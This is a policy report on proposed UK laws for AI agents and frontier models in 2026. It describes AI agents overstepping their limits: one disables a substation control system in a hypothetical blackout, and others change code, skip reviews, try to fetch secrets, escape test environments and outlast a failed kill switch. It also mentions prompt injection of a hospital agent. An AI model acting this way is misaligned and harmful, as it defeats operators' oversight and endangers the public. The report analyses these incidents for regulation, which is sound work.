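The regulations could provide for inspections, tests and interviews, and penalties for people who do not cooperate. Smith reads the power to test as allowing the government to test companies' systems itself and to make developers test their own models. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the purpose is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

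The clause leaves much of the substance to regulations, and nobody has new duties until ministers make them. It does not define "AI agent", so ministers will have to decide whether the term includes, for instance, a chatbot that can send emails but asks permission each time. They will also have to decide which organisations are covered and how serious a compromise must be to count.

The trigger is narrower than the phrase "powers over AI agents" suggests. The table shows how it would apply to some invented cases if its words are given their ordinary meaning.

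| Case | Does the trigger fit? |
|---|---|
| A water company's agent switches off a safety alarm while trying to finish a routine job | Yes; this is the clearest case |
| An attacker hides instructions in an email, and a hospital's own agent obeys them and leaks passwords | Probably, because the hospital has lost control of its agent |
| A developer's agents escape from a test and break into a hospital | Probably, if the regulations apply to agents that the hospital does not run |
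| A criminal tells an agent to attack a port, and it does | Probably not, because the agent did what its user wanted |
| An agent tries to copy passwords, and security software stops it | Probably not, because nothing was compromised |

The port would still have to report the criminal's attack as an ordinary incident. But the new investigative powers would probably not apply, even if the model's safeguards had failed badly. The same is true of the hospital ransom attack described earlier in connection with the Regulatory Innovation Office. Only a developer's failure to control its own agents clearly fits the clause, although a failure to stop misuse may look the same to the victim.

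Jack Miller of the security company HelmGuard makes a different criticism in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for LBC. He argues that "you can't lose oversight you never had". Many companies do not monitor their agents, so on his reading they might escape the clause. A court would probably reject that argument, because the clause refers to oversight or control, and a company whose agent has shut down a pumping station against its wishes has lost control of the agent even if it never monitored it. Still, ministers could easily remove the doubt by writing "absence or loss" into the regulations, if the Act allows it.

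### Whether it reaches the companies that train models

Smith argues that the clause would let the British government regulate AI companies located anywhere. This is a fair warning about what the regulations might do. A power to test an agent is of little use if it covers only the software the victim has installed, because the model that makes the decisions usually runs on the developer's servers. An investigator would want to see the developer's records and perhaps rerun the task on the same version of the model. To be useful, the regulations will probably have to apply to some developers.

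Her claim overstates what the Bill does. The powers apply only after a compromise has happened, whereas a frontier law would let a regulator act before an incident. Ministers could not use the Bill's powers to inspect OpenAI because a new model looked dangerous, or to delay the model's release. The government's factsheet, *Agentic AI resilience measures*, says the measures are not a general framework for AI governance. The factsheet has no legal force, and a later minister could want wider powers, but the wording of the trigger supports its description.

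Developers might also come under the rest of the Bill, by routes that have little to do with the new clause.

#### As a digital service

The NIS Regulations already cover search engines, and many people now put their questions to chatbots instead. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service. In her explanatory statement, published in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), she described this as a probing amendment, which peers use to make ministers explain a text rather than to change it. She wanted to know whether the definition already included large language models and chatbots.

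She had to ask, which suggests that it doesn't clearly do so. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet could arguably be providing cloud computing, and Google and Microsoft certainly provide it. But their duties as cloud companies are to keep the service secure and running, and a customer's agent can do something disastrous while running on a secure service.

#### As a critical supplier

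Smith argues more specifically that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, both the model and its developer could come within the Bill as a critical supplier. The argument is sound for hosted models. A regulator can designate a supplier if an incident affecting it could disrupt an essential service badly enough to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life. A developer whose model helps to run the grid could meet that test, especially if several network companies relied on the same model. An American developer would not be exempt, because the Bill covers companies that provide relevant services in Britain wherever they are established, as Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says of the data centres and other businesses the Bill adds.

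The argument is much weaker for open-weight models. If an electricity company has downloaded a model and runs it on its own computers, an incident at the developer cannot disrupt the company. The developer may not know that the company exists. It would be hard to call the developer a supplier, let alone a critical one.

Designation also depends on how an operator uses the model. An operator that can switch its agent off and put engineers back in charge within minutes is not critically dependent on the agent's developer. Regulators should want operators to have this fallback, but it would make developers harder to designate.

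Even a developer designated as a critical supplier would mostly owe duties about its own computer systems, and regulations would set out the details. The critical supplier category does not itself require a company to show that its model won't help to build a weapon. The new clause is therefore the only way of bringing developers under the Bill that is designed for investigating why a model behaved as it did.

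### An electricity company's agent

Suppose a company that distributes electricity to two million homes uses an AI agent to plan maintenance and adjust settings at its substations. The agent runs on an American developer's model, which the company pays to use over the internet. One night the agent receives a stream of false alarms. It has been instructed to clear alarms quickly, and after about forty steps it disables the control system that is producing them. Engineers can no longer operate the substations remotely, and 200,000 homes lose power for three hours.

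The company would have to report even though nobody attacked it, because a failure that harms the operation of the systems behind an essential service counts as an incident under the regulations if its effects are serious. The table sets out the duties each party would have if the Bill became law. The final column is tentative because ministers have not written the regulations it depends on.

| Organisation | Duty to report | Who could inspect it under the rest of the Bill | What regulations under the new clause might add |
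|---|---|---|---|
| The electricity company | A first warning within 24 hours and a full report within 72 | Ofgem | Tests of the agent, and interviews with the engineers who set it up |
| An IT firm that ran the agent for the company, if it is a medium or large managed service provider | A report to the Information Commission and a warning to customers who are likely to be affected | The Information Commission | The same |
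| The American developer, if Ofgem had already designated it as a critical supplier | Whatever regulations require of critical suppliers | Ofgem | Records of what the model did, tests of the model, interviews |
| The American developer, if nobody had designated it | None | Nobody | The same, but only if the regulations extend to developers |

*Incident reporting*, a government factsheet on the Bill, describes an IT firm's duty to warn its customers. This could be the most useful duty in this example, because if the firm ran similar agents for other network companies, those companies could switch the agents off the night they were warned.

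Ofgem would first ask the electricity company why one agent could disable a control system without a person's approval, and whether anyone had tested how the agent responded to false alarms. The company could breach its duties by giving an agent too much access, even if the model behaved exactly as its developer had promised. It could not defend itself just by blaming the developer in California. Ministers also plan to specify how regulated companies should manage risks from their suppliers, for example through contracts, security checks or plans for carrying on without a supplier. A careful company would already have a contract that obliged the developer to help after an incident.

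But a contract gives the company only what it negotiated. The developer might hand over the record of the agent's actions but refuse to say whether other customers had reported similar behaviour, or whether its own tests had shown the model disabling alarms. Those answers matter most to the rest of the country, because without them an Ofgem inspector could find out from the electricity company why the power failed in one region, but not whether the same model was about to do the same thing in another.

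Regulations that covered the developer would help here. They could require it to disclose earlier incidents, keep its records, and run the same task again under supervision. Investigators would need to act quickly because companies often delete customers' data after a few weeks to protect privacy. They would also need people who understood frontier models. Ofgem sent its director for cyber regulation and artificial intelligence to give evidence on the Bill (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)*), so the regulator treats the two subjects together, but AISI has much more experience of testing such models.

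If the developer refused, ministers would face the familiar problem of enforcing British law against an American company. Their position would be stronger than in a dispute over an unreleased model, because the developer would have a British customer that could stop paying.

None of this would have stopped the blackout. Even with the clause in force, no one in government could have required the developer, before the incident, to test how its model handled false alarms.

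### What peers proposed instead

#### Lord Tarassenko and AISI's powers

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and professor of engineering at Oxford, wanted the Bill to give AISI statutory powers. Mondaq links his three amendments to the Hugging Face attack.

His approach has an advantage in the electricity example. AISI might have found the model's tendency to disable alarms before any network company used the model, and with a legal power it would not have needed the developer's permission to examine it. The government's clause would bring in the experts only after the electricity supply had failed.

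But the cyber bill was an awkward place for this, because AISI also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, which have little to do with network security. Powers limited to cyber risks would have covered only part of AISI's work, and could have forced a developer to hand over a model for cyber tests while leaving it free to refuse others. That is a reason to prefer a separate bill, but a weaker one because ministers were not drafting such a bill. In November they had still not committed to a statutory AISI.

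#### Lord Birt and an Office for Cyber Resilience

Lord Birt, a former director-general of the BBC, objected more to the number of sectors the Bill leaves out than to its treatment of AI. He proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience with a wide remit, which could recommend adding sectors as new threats appeared.

Recent cyber-attacks support Lord Birt's argument. One stopped Marks & Spencer from selling online for several weeks, and another halted production at Jaguar Land Rover for over a month. Miller notes that Marks & Spencer lost about £300 million in profit, and that the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers going. The NIS Regulations do not class clothes retail or car manufacturing as essential services, so Jaguar Land Rover would have no duty under them to report it if an AI agent shut down the same factories.

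The government rejected the single-regulator model. Its usual reason, that regulators need to know their own sectors, is a good one here because an inspector at a substation has to understand electricity as well as software. Lord Birt's office could have left those inspections to Ofgem and covered the sectors that have no cyber regulator, but ministers would then have had to decide what new duties to place on thousands of shops and manufacturers. The office would have brought together reports about AI from different sectors, making it easier to spot a pattern in one model's failures. It would have had no greater power over the model's developer unless Parliament added it.

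### Near misses

Miller's company began monitoring its own AI agents and found they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in outside software without approval. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but the company's defences blocked the attempt. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where a person checking only the finished work would not have seen them. Miller sells security, so he has an interest in alarming his readers, but AISI saw similar unsanctioned actions in its own tests that summer.

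He points out that under the Bill a company would report the attempt to fetch secrets "voluntarily, if at all", because it caused no incident. In February, the Conservative technology spokesman Ben Spencer had already proposed that reports should take account of previously unseen failures in AI systems, including those whose effects someone had "mitigated or prevented", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). In October, ministers were still only promising to look into near misses.

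The Bill covers the subject slightly more than he suggests. It requires data centre operators to report an incident that "could have had" a significant impact, even if it did not. Something must still have happened to their systems, so a blocked attempt might not count, but the wording shows that Parliament can require companies to report harm they narrowly avoided.

A duty to report every near miss would be a mistake. An agent that works through a hundred steps may try several things that its permissions don't allow, and a company running thousands of agents could produce far more reports than Ofgem could read. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, wanted to narrow the Bill's reporting test for a related reason. Her amendment, listed by UK Parliament, would replace "capable of having" with "likely to have". A sensible reporting duty for agents would need a high threshold, such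 as an agent obtaining a password it should not have or switching off something meant to restrain it.

Even the existing duty to report actual incidents may not be working well. An MP told regulators in February that some in industry were worried by low levels of reporting and enforcement under the 2018 regulations. If companies do not always report attacks they have suffered, they are unlikely to volunteer reports of embarrassing near misses.

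### A short time to debate it

Peers had seven days between the tabling of the clause and report stage, and another seven before third reading. The Bill had already passed committee stage, so the clause missed the line-by-line scrutiny given there. The government also tabled it alongside dozens of other amendments, some of which raised large questions about national security and procurement.

Two days before report stage, Smith predicted that Monday's debate would probably be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause. She was wrong about the Commons, because Lords amendments have to go back to MPs, who debated the Bill in late November. But that debate did not make up for the missing committee stage. Chi Onwurah wanted to hear of one incident that the clause would cover, and the minister replied that he might need to answer by letter.

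The answer was poor, because there had been several examples over the summer, but it may have been honest. The definition of an agent and the list of affected companies were still to come, so a minister could not say for certain which of those incidents the regulations would cover. Urgency was a respectable reason to use a nearly finished bill, but a less convincing reason to leave so much undecided, because the government had known about the Hugging Face attack since July.

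Most of the important choices will therefore be made in the consultation with industry and the secondary legislation that Telecompaper says will follow. Companies will be able to argue over the definition of an agent during the consultation, but MPs will have less influence because they can hardly ever amend regulations. The government had not announced a date for the consultation when it tabled the clause. On 1 December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming", which suggests that it had not yet received Royal Assent.

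## November and December 2026: the proposed AI Safety and Security Bill and the Prime Minister's response

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked ministers to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would apply while companies were still building their models, whereas the government's clause on AI agents would apply only after something had gone wrong in a computer system. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI might outrun human control. He proposed an international agreement but did not commit to a domestic bill.

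### How the committee reached its proposal

The committee mainly scrutinises the business department and came to AI safety through its work on the economy. In September it published letters inviting four developers to a hearing. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, and whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and signs that human control was failing.

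The hearing on 13 October had three panels of witnesses, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, appeared first, with the researchers Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. Policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed. Henry de Zoete of AISI appeared last, with senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department.

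The companies disagreed about whether they should face binding rules. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic called voluntary commitments insufficient and said the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. When asked directly whether he supported a binding framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind replied that his company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta was glad that Britain already had sector regulators to build on.

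Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told Wired that he had wanted the session to expose these differences and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. He was therefore hardly neutral, but the companies' answers were their own. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, also supported his case by confirming that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment.

The committee agreed its report four weeks after the hearing. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. The report's central finding was that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI. Little had more or less admitted this already, so the report's list of ten gaps, with a remedy for each, is more useful. The MPs plan further reports, and asked for evidence on a global convention at the same time.

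### The ten gaps

According to SCL, the committee wants developers of "designated high-risk systems" to substantiate their safety claims. The bill would still need a threshold for deciding which systems to designate. "High-risk" is also a different test from "most capable", and could cover specialised models as well as chatbots.

#### Deciding which risks are acceptable

Each developer now sets its own risk thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. The committee wants ministers to set the limits because they answer to Parliament. AISI would give ministers technical evidence. The public and companies would be entitled to know who set a limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

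The difficulty is in turning a political judgement into something testers can measure. Suppose ministers decide that no model may add more than one chance in a thousand per year of a successful biological attack. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly:

**number of people who try in a year × increase in each person's chance of success**

If ten people attempt an attack and the model raises each one's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, the added risk is 1 in 1,000, which is the limit. If a hundred people try, the added risk is ten times the limit. AISI's tests can help to estimate how much the model raises each attacker's chance, but estimating the number of attackers is a job for the intelligence services, whose figure may be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

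Ministers would probably do better to set limits on what a model can help a novice do, and to explain why they think that level of help is tolerable. British safety regulators have done something similar for nuclear power and other hazardous industries, where they have long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most a member of the public should bear.

Defining the limit only by outcome would be less helpful. Labour MP Alex Sobel's private member's bill on superintelligence would ban AI capable of causing serious damage to UK security, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Booth-Smith told MPs Anthropic's Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. A model like that might already meet Sobel's definition, although few people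 would call it superintelligent.

#### Access and independent verification

De Zoete told MPs that AISI does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing one that AISI considers dangerous. The committee wants a legal right of access to models and independent checks on what developers say about them. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A developer that gave an approved chatbot access to customers' bank accounts, for example, could not rely on the original tests.

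Few organisations can do this work, and they depend on the developers they are supposed to check. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A panel advising California's governor suggested that state officials license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

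The British committee would be wise to copy that idea. It hopes Britain will become a leading exporter of AI assurance, but the industry's main customers would be the developers it audits, and auditors who choose their own clients have a reason not to annoy them.

#### Training, internal use and release

Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", and offered this as proof that the company takes safety seriously. It is decent evidence, because cancelling a flagship product is expensive. But OpenAI made the decision itself, after training the model, and nobody in Britain could have ordered it to cancel the release.

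The committee wants independent scrutiny of a safety assessment before a company deploys a high-risk system. It also wants controls on training and internal use, including containment requirements that a regulator can enforce. These controls would cover incidents like the summer's escapes from test environments.

Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator would have to inspect the arrangements for training and testing it. Inspectors could ask whether the test machines can reach the internet, which passwords the agents hold, and who can cut the connection outside working hours. These fairly ordinary questions do not require anyone to predict what the model will be able to do, but inspectors would need access to the site, or at least truthful answers.

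#### Incident reporting

No British law requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped, and the committee wants mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. Ministers will probably find this recommendation the easiest to accept, since OpenAI has asked for mandatory reporting and Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly.

The main problem is the number of reports a regulator might receive. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable limits. A British regulator that received 20,000 reports a year would need about 12 full-time staff if each report took an hour to review, or about 90 if each took a working day.

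A regulator could manage the first of those workloads, so it might require a short standard form for most cases and a full account of the worst. The law would have to define the worst cases, because otherwise a cautious company would send a full account of every case.

#### The power to stop

MPs asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or AISI warned them about a model. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Duff Gordon said OpenAI could halt the training or deployment of a model it controlled. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence. At present the company decides what is convincing, but the committee would give that decision to a regulator.

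According to a Mondaq article by lawyers, the government had recently rejected a "kill switch", meaning a power to turn off a model in an emergency. The article argues that such a power can be effective only with international agreement. That is right if the aim is to stop a model everywhere, but Parliament could still let a regulator stop its supply to British customers.

Even then, a regulator might be reluctant to switch off a model. If thousands of doctors' surgeries used software built on it, a sudden shutdown could harm patients before the danger had harmed anyone. The Act would therefore also need to allow smaller steps, such as ordering the developer to stop taking new customers, disable one capability or disconnect the model from other software.

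#### Open-weight releases

No British rule specifically prevents a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low cost of open-weight models to speed up their adoption, which could spread systems developed abroad widely through the British economy. It wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse.

A regulator would have good reason to ask for more evidence before an open release than before a hosted one. If testers miss a flaw in a hosted model, its developer can correct it for every customer at once. A correction to an open-weight model protects the public only if everyone who has downloaded the model installs it, and criminals would not do so.

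But many of the companies publishing these models are Chinese and have little reason to ask a British regulator for permission. Parliament could stop hospitals or British hosting companies from using models that nobody had assessed. This would reduce accidents in British systems but would not stop an attacker who downloaded the same model in another country.

#### Liability

Responsibility usually falls on the organisation that uses an AI system, even if the fault lies in a model it did not train. The committee wants ministers to clarify who is responsible along the supply chain and to give people effective ways to seek redress.

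Responsibility would be hard to prove when several companies had contributed to one failure. A hospital's assistant might give bad advice because of the model, the supplier's instructions or the hospital's own out-of-date records, and the patient would not have access to any of these. Parliament could require the developer to disclose its records, or require courts to presume that the model was at fault unless the developer showed otherwise. Damages also become a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

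Courts may clarify some of this before Parliament does. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyber-attacks that its agents carried out. A judgment there would not bind British courts, but it would show how a judge assigns responsibility for attacks that no person ordered.

#### Whistleblowers

British employment law already protects workers who report certain dangers, but former employees told the committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the risk of losing money discourage AI company staff from speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result.

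The committee recommends protected channels for whistleblowers. They would help an engineer at Google DeepMind in London much more than one in San Francisco, whose contract and shares come under American law. Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to let staff anywhere speak to the British regulator. An American employee might still hesitate, because a British official could not protect them from a lawsuit in California.

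### The proposed regulator

The committee wants a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI. It would have powers to:

- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit deployment;
- suspend a service if its risks cannot be controlled.

Ministers would set the limits, AISI would provide evidence, and the regulator would enforce the requirements. The general arguments for and against separating AISI from an enforcer apply, but this arrangement would also have to work quickly. If AISI found a few days before a model's release that the model could help someone make a weapon, the regulator would not have time for a three-month investigation before acting.

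A sensible Act would let it order a short pause immediately and justify it afterwards. Companies would need a fast appeal, because a mistaken pause could be expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, a training run on 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, so a two-week pause could waste about $67 million unless the developer found another use for the chips. That is a large loss, though small compared with the harm from a serious escape.

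The timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI development that worries the committee. The current session of Parliament opened in May 2026, so the next will probably begin in 2027. A bill introduced that summer might well still be in Parliament in November, when Britain is due to host the G20 leaders. After it passed, the regulator would need time to recruit staff. Ministers could shorten the timetable by publishing a draft bill during the current session.

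### A developer with no British premises

Suppose a developer has all its offices, staff and training computers in California. British customers reach its model through its own website or through an American cloud company that runs a copy in a data centre near London. The table shows what each proposed power might achieve if Parliament applied the Act to foreign suppliers.

| Power | What the regulator could do | Where it would fall short |
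|---|---|---|
| Require verification | Make an independent report a condition of selling the model in Britain | The developer could leave the British market, or the American government could forbid access |
| Pause training | Order a pause and threaten the developer's British sales | No British court can shut down computers in California, and the regulator might not know about the training run |
| Delay or prohibit deployment | Forbid the cloud company from offering the model in Britain and seek a court order blocking the website | The developer could release the model elsewhere, and attackers abroad could use it against Britain |
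| Suspend a service | Order the cloud company to turn off the copy near London | Copies abroad would keep running, and British customers would lose the service |

The cloud company is the regulator's best target because it has staff and property in Britain. Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI does not always control its models when someone else hosts them. This seriously limits a developer's promise to switch off a dangerous model, but a British regulator could deal with the host directly. A bill that placed duties only on developers would miss that opportunity.

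The power to pause training is the weakest against this company and the most relevant to loss of control. The threat of losing British sales might work on a developer with many customers in Britain, but it would have no effect on a company that had not yet sold anything, or on one that believed it was a few weeks from a decisive lead over its rivals.

California could do much more. CalMatters reports that the panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system. The panel also recommended requiring large developers to show that they can shut down their models, and allowing limits on the use of AI to design AI. Many of the companies are based in California, so its courts could enforce a shutdown order.

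California's legislators had not yet turned these recommendations into bills. If they did, a British regulator might achieve more by sharing evidence with its Californian counterpart than by issuing its own order to pause training.

### Specific rules and a general duty to prevent harm

The ten gaps mostly call for specific powers and requirements, but the committee does not think these would be enough. It proposes five approaches that would work together:

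- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for individuals;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety.

A specific rule sets out exactly what a company must do, such as report an incident within 24 hours. An inspector can check whether the company complied, and a small company can understand the rule without a large legal department. But a company can comply with a specific rule and still be careless. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A rule requiring developers to install an automatic kill switch would not have prevented this.

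A general duty would let the regulator ask whether the developer had tested the switch, and how often. It could also cover dangers that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the Act. British health and safety law has worked like this since 1974. Employers must protect their workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable, and an employer on trial must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A similar rule would suit AI, because the developer knows far more than the regulator about what it could have done.

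A general duty is weak because nobody agrees what a reasonable developer would do. Factory owners can look to decades of accidents, court judgments and official guidance, while frontier developers have a few years of experience and are still inventing their safety methods. A duty to prevent all harm would be impossible to meet, but a duty to do what is practicable could let a company release a dangerous model because no better safeguard existed. The law would also need a fixed limit for the most serious risks, which would apply even to a developer that had done its best.

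Parliament could therefore use specific rules for matters an inspector can check, such as access, reporting and obeying an order to stop, and add a general duty to cover careless conduct that the rules miss. The regulator would need to publish guidance on the duty and update it often. Otherwise, companies would learn what the law required only when one of them was prosecuted.

The other approaches deal with narrower parts of the problem. Digital rights would help someone wrongly refused a job or loan by an automated system, but would do little against an escaped agent. Criminal penalties might deter a person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and shares the result, since the committee wants offences to cover activities that enable misuse as well as misuse itself. They would seldom deter a criminal group or a hostile state operating from abroad.

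A convention is the only approach that could directly limit training in the United States and China, but both countries would have to consent. The committee gave ministers three months, until 18 February 2027, to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency, their negotiating priorities and the names of the ministers responsible. It also said that working towards an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

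### AISI's letter of 29 November

On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and the government published their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day. They told him AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was accelerating. They thought the prospect of recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

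The directors said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without people. They were also highly uncertain about their main conclusion, that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them.

AISI's measurements of cyber-attack skills give some support to the claim about speed. According to ITPro, the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. Over two years, task length grows eightfold if it doubles every eight months and about 28-fold if it doubles every five.

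But breaking into a network differs from inventing a better way to train a model, because a hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, while a researcher may wait weeks to learn whether an idea was any good. The cyber trend is a reason to take recursive self-improvement seriously, but it isn't a basis for predicting when it will happen.

The directors wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", which may be the letter's most important point for lawmakers. The committee wants developers to provide evidence of safety before release, but if the directors are right, developers of much more capable models could not honestly provide it. A regulator would then have to block their release or accept weak evidence. That choice is the main political question, and a bill that left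 it to the regulator would avoid it.

### What Burnham proposed

Burnham read parts of the letter aloud on 30 November, in his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other select committees. "Nations must urgently come together", he said, behind the principle that humans always retain control of AI. He called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street set out in a press release:

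- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The middle two guardrails closely match what the Commons committee wanted on incidents and verification. None of the guardrails mentions liability, whistleblowers or irreversible releases. The first comes close to a power to stop a model, but it does not specify whether the developer or a government would "step in", which matters most when the two disagree.

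Burnham used "tipping point" in two senses. In the press release it meant AI that could improve itself without human direction. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he also told the MPs that AI was at a point where it could tip into a technology that creates significant harm. The letter is some evidence for the first warning, though it contains no claim to know how close that point was.

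For the second, Burnham cited a recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), after which the department had taken services offline. He said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Officials had found no sign that anyone had taken personal data, and benefit payments continued. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government did not break that figure down, so some of the increase could come from organisations checking more carefully for AI use.

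Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He said he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, while other departments are responsible for business policy and the cyber bill. The new committee could settle disputes between them about who should draft an AI law, but only if Burnham wants such a law.

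Burnham's main aim is a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He accepted that the world could not wait until then. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

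### Which steps bind anyone

Almost none of this created a legal duty. The table gives the position at the beginning of December.

| Step | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Security Bill | A committee's recommendation, with no published text | Nobody |
| Four guardrails | The Prime Minister's proposal to other governments | Nobody |
| Manchester Compact | An aim for November 2027 | Nobody, unless governments agree to it and choose a binding form |
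| AISI's international standards | Promised before the Miami meeting, for discussion | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Request that companies be transparent and accept independent evaluation | Made | Nobody; companies may refuse |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced | Ministers, who must support what it decides |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still in Parliament | Operators and their suppliers once it is law, and possibly developers through later regulations |

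The cyber bill was the only domestic legislation on AI risks that Downing Street named. It did not cover the government's own services, an omission that the DWP attack made embarrassing. Ministers promised an amendment requiring the government to review whether the bill should cover them, but a review does not require any department to improve its security. The Budget had also put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences. That money is a firmer commitment than the guardrails, though it places no duty on developers.

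G20 agreements are normally political promises, and members reach them by consensus, so the compact will need President Trump's support. According to Fladgate, he told the United Nations in September that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax". He could block a strong text, or sign a weak one resembling the promises companies made at Seoul. Britain would have more influence over the negotiations if it already had a law to show other governments, which is a reason to start on the domestic bill before November 2027.

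### Responses

The two developers that supported mandatory rules in October had not yet seen the committee's detailed proposals, so their support was not an endorsement of those proposals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closer to endorsing them in a November essay on principles for AI legislation. IBTimes UK reports that he wanted risk assessments, testing, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. Burnham had spoken to him and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI.

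Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobbied for new regulations while asking for exemptions from competition law. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. His concern is a fair reason to examine any rule that leading companies propose, particularly one that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, but it does not explain why a company would volunteer to be overseen by a regulator that could stop its releases.

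Other critics thought Burnham was too deferential to developers. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should not need developers' permission to see how they govern their data, and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That is close to the committee's position. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, told BBC Newsnight that he expected a large number of hacking incidents in 2027, some of them possibly extremely severe. If he is right, a law that takes effect in 2028 will be too late to prevent those incidents.

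Support for stronger rules crossed party lines, but the parties did not all want the same thing. The Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, had pressed Burnham in September about AISI's access to models. LBC reported that Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, had asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence the same week. Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs sit on the committee that proposed the bill, but they do not speak for their parties there.

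In September, the King also brought the leaders of frontier AI companies together at Dumfries House in Scotland and urged them to establish controls, according to Fladgate. Another meeting with him was planned for 4 December. He can convene people who might decline a minister's invitation, but he has no power to impose legal duties on them.

By the beginning of December, ministers had not committed to the AI Safety and Security Bill or published a reply to the committee. Governments usually have two months to answer a select committee. Rijo (2026) described this deadline for the human rights committee's report in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The same period would give ministers until 18 January 2027 to reply.
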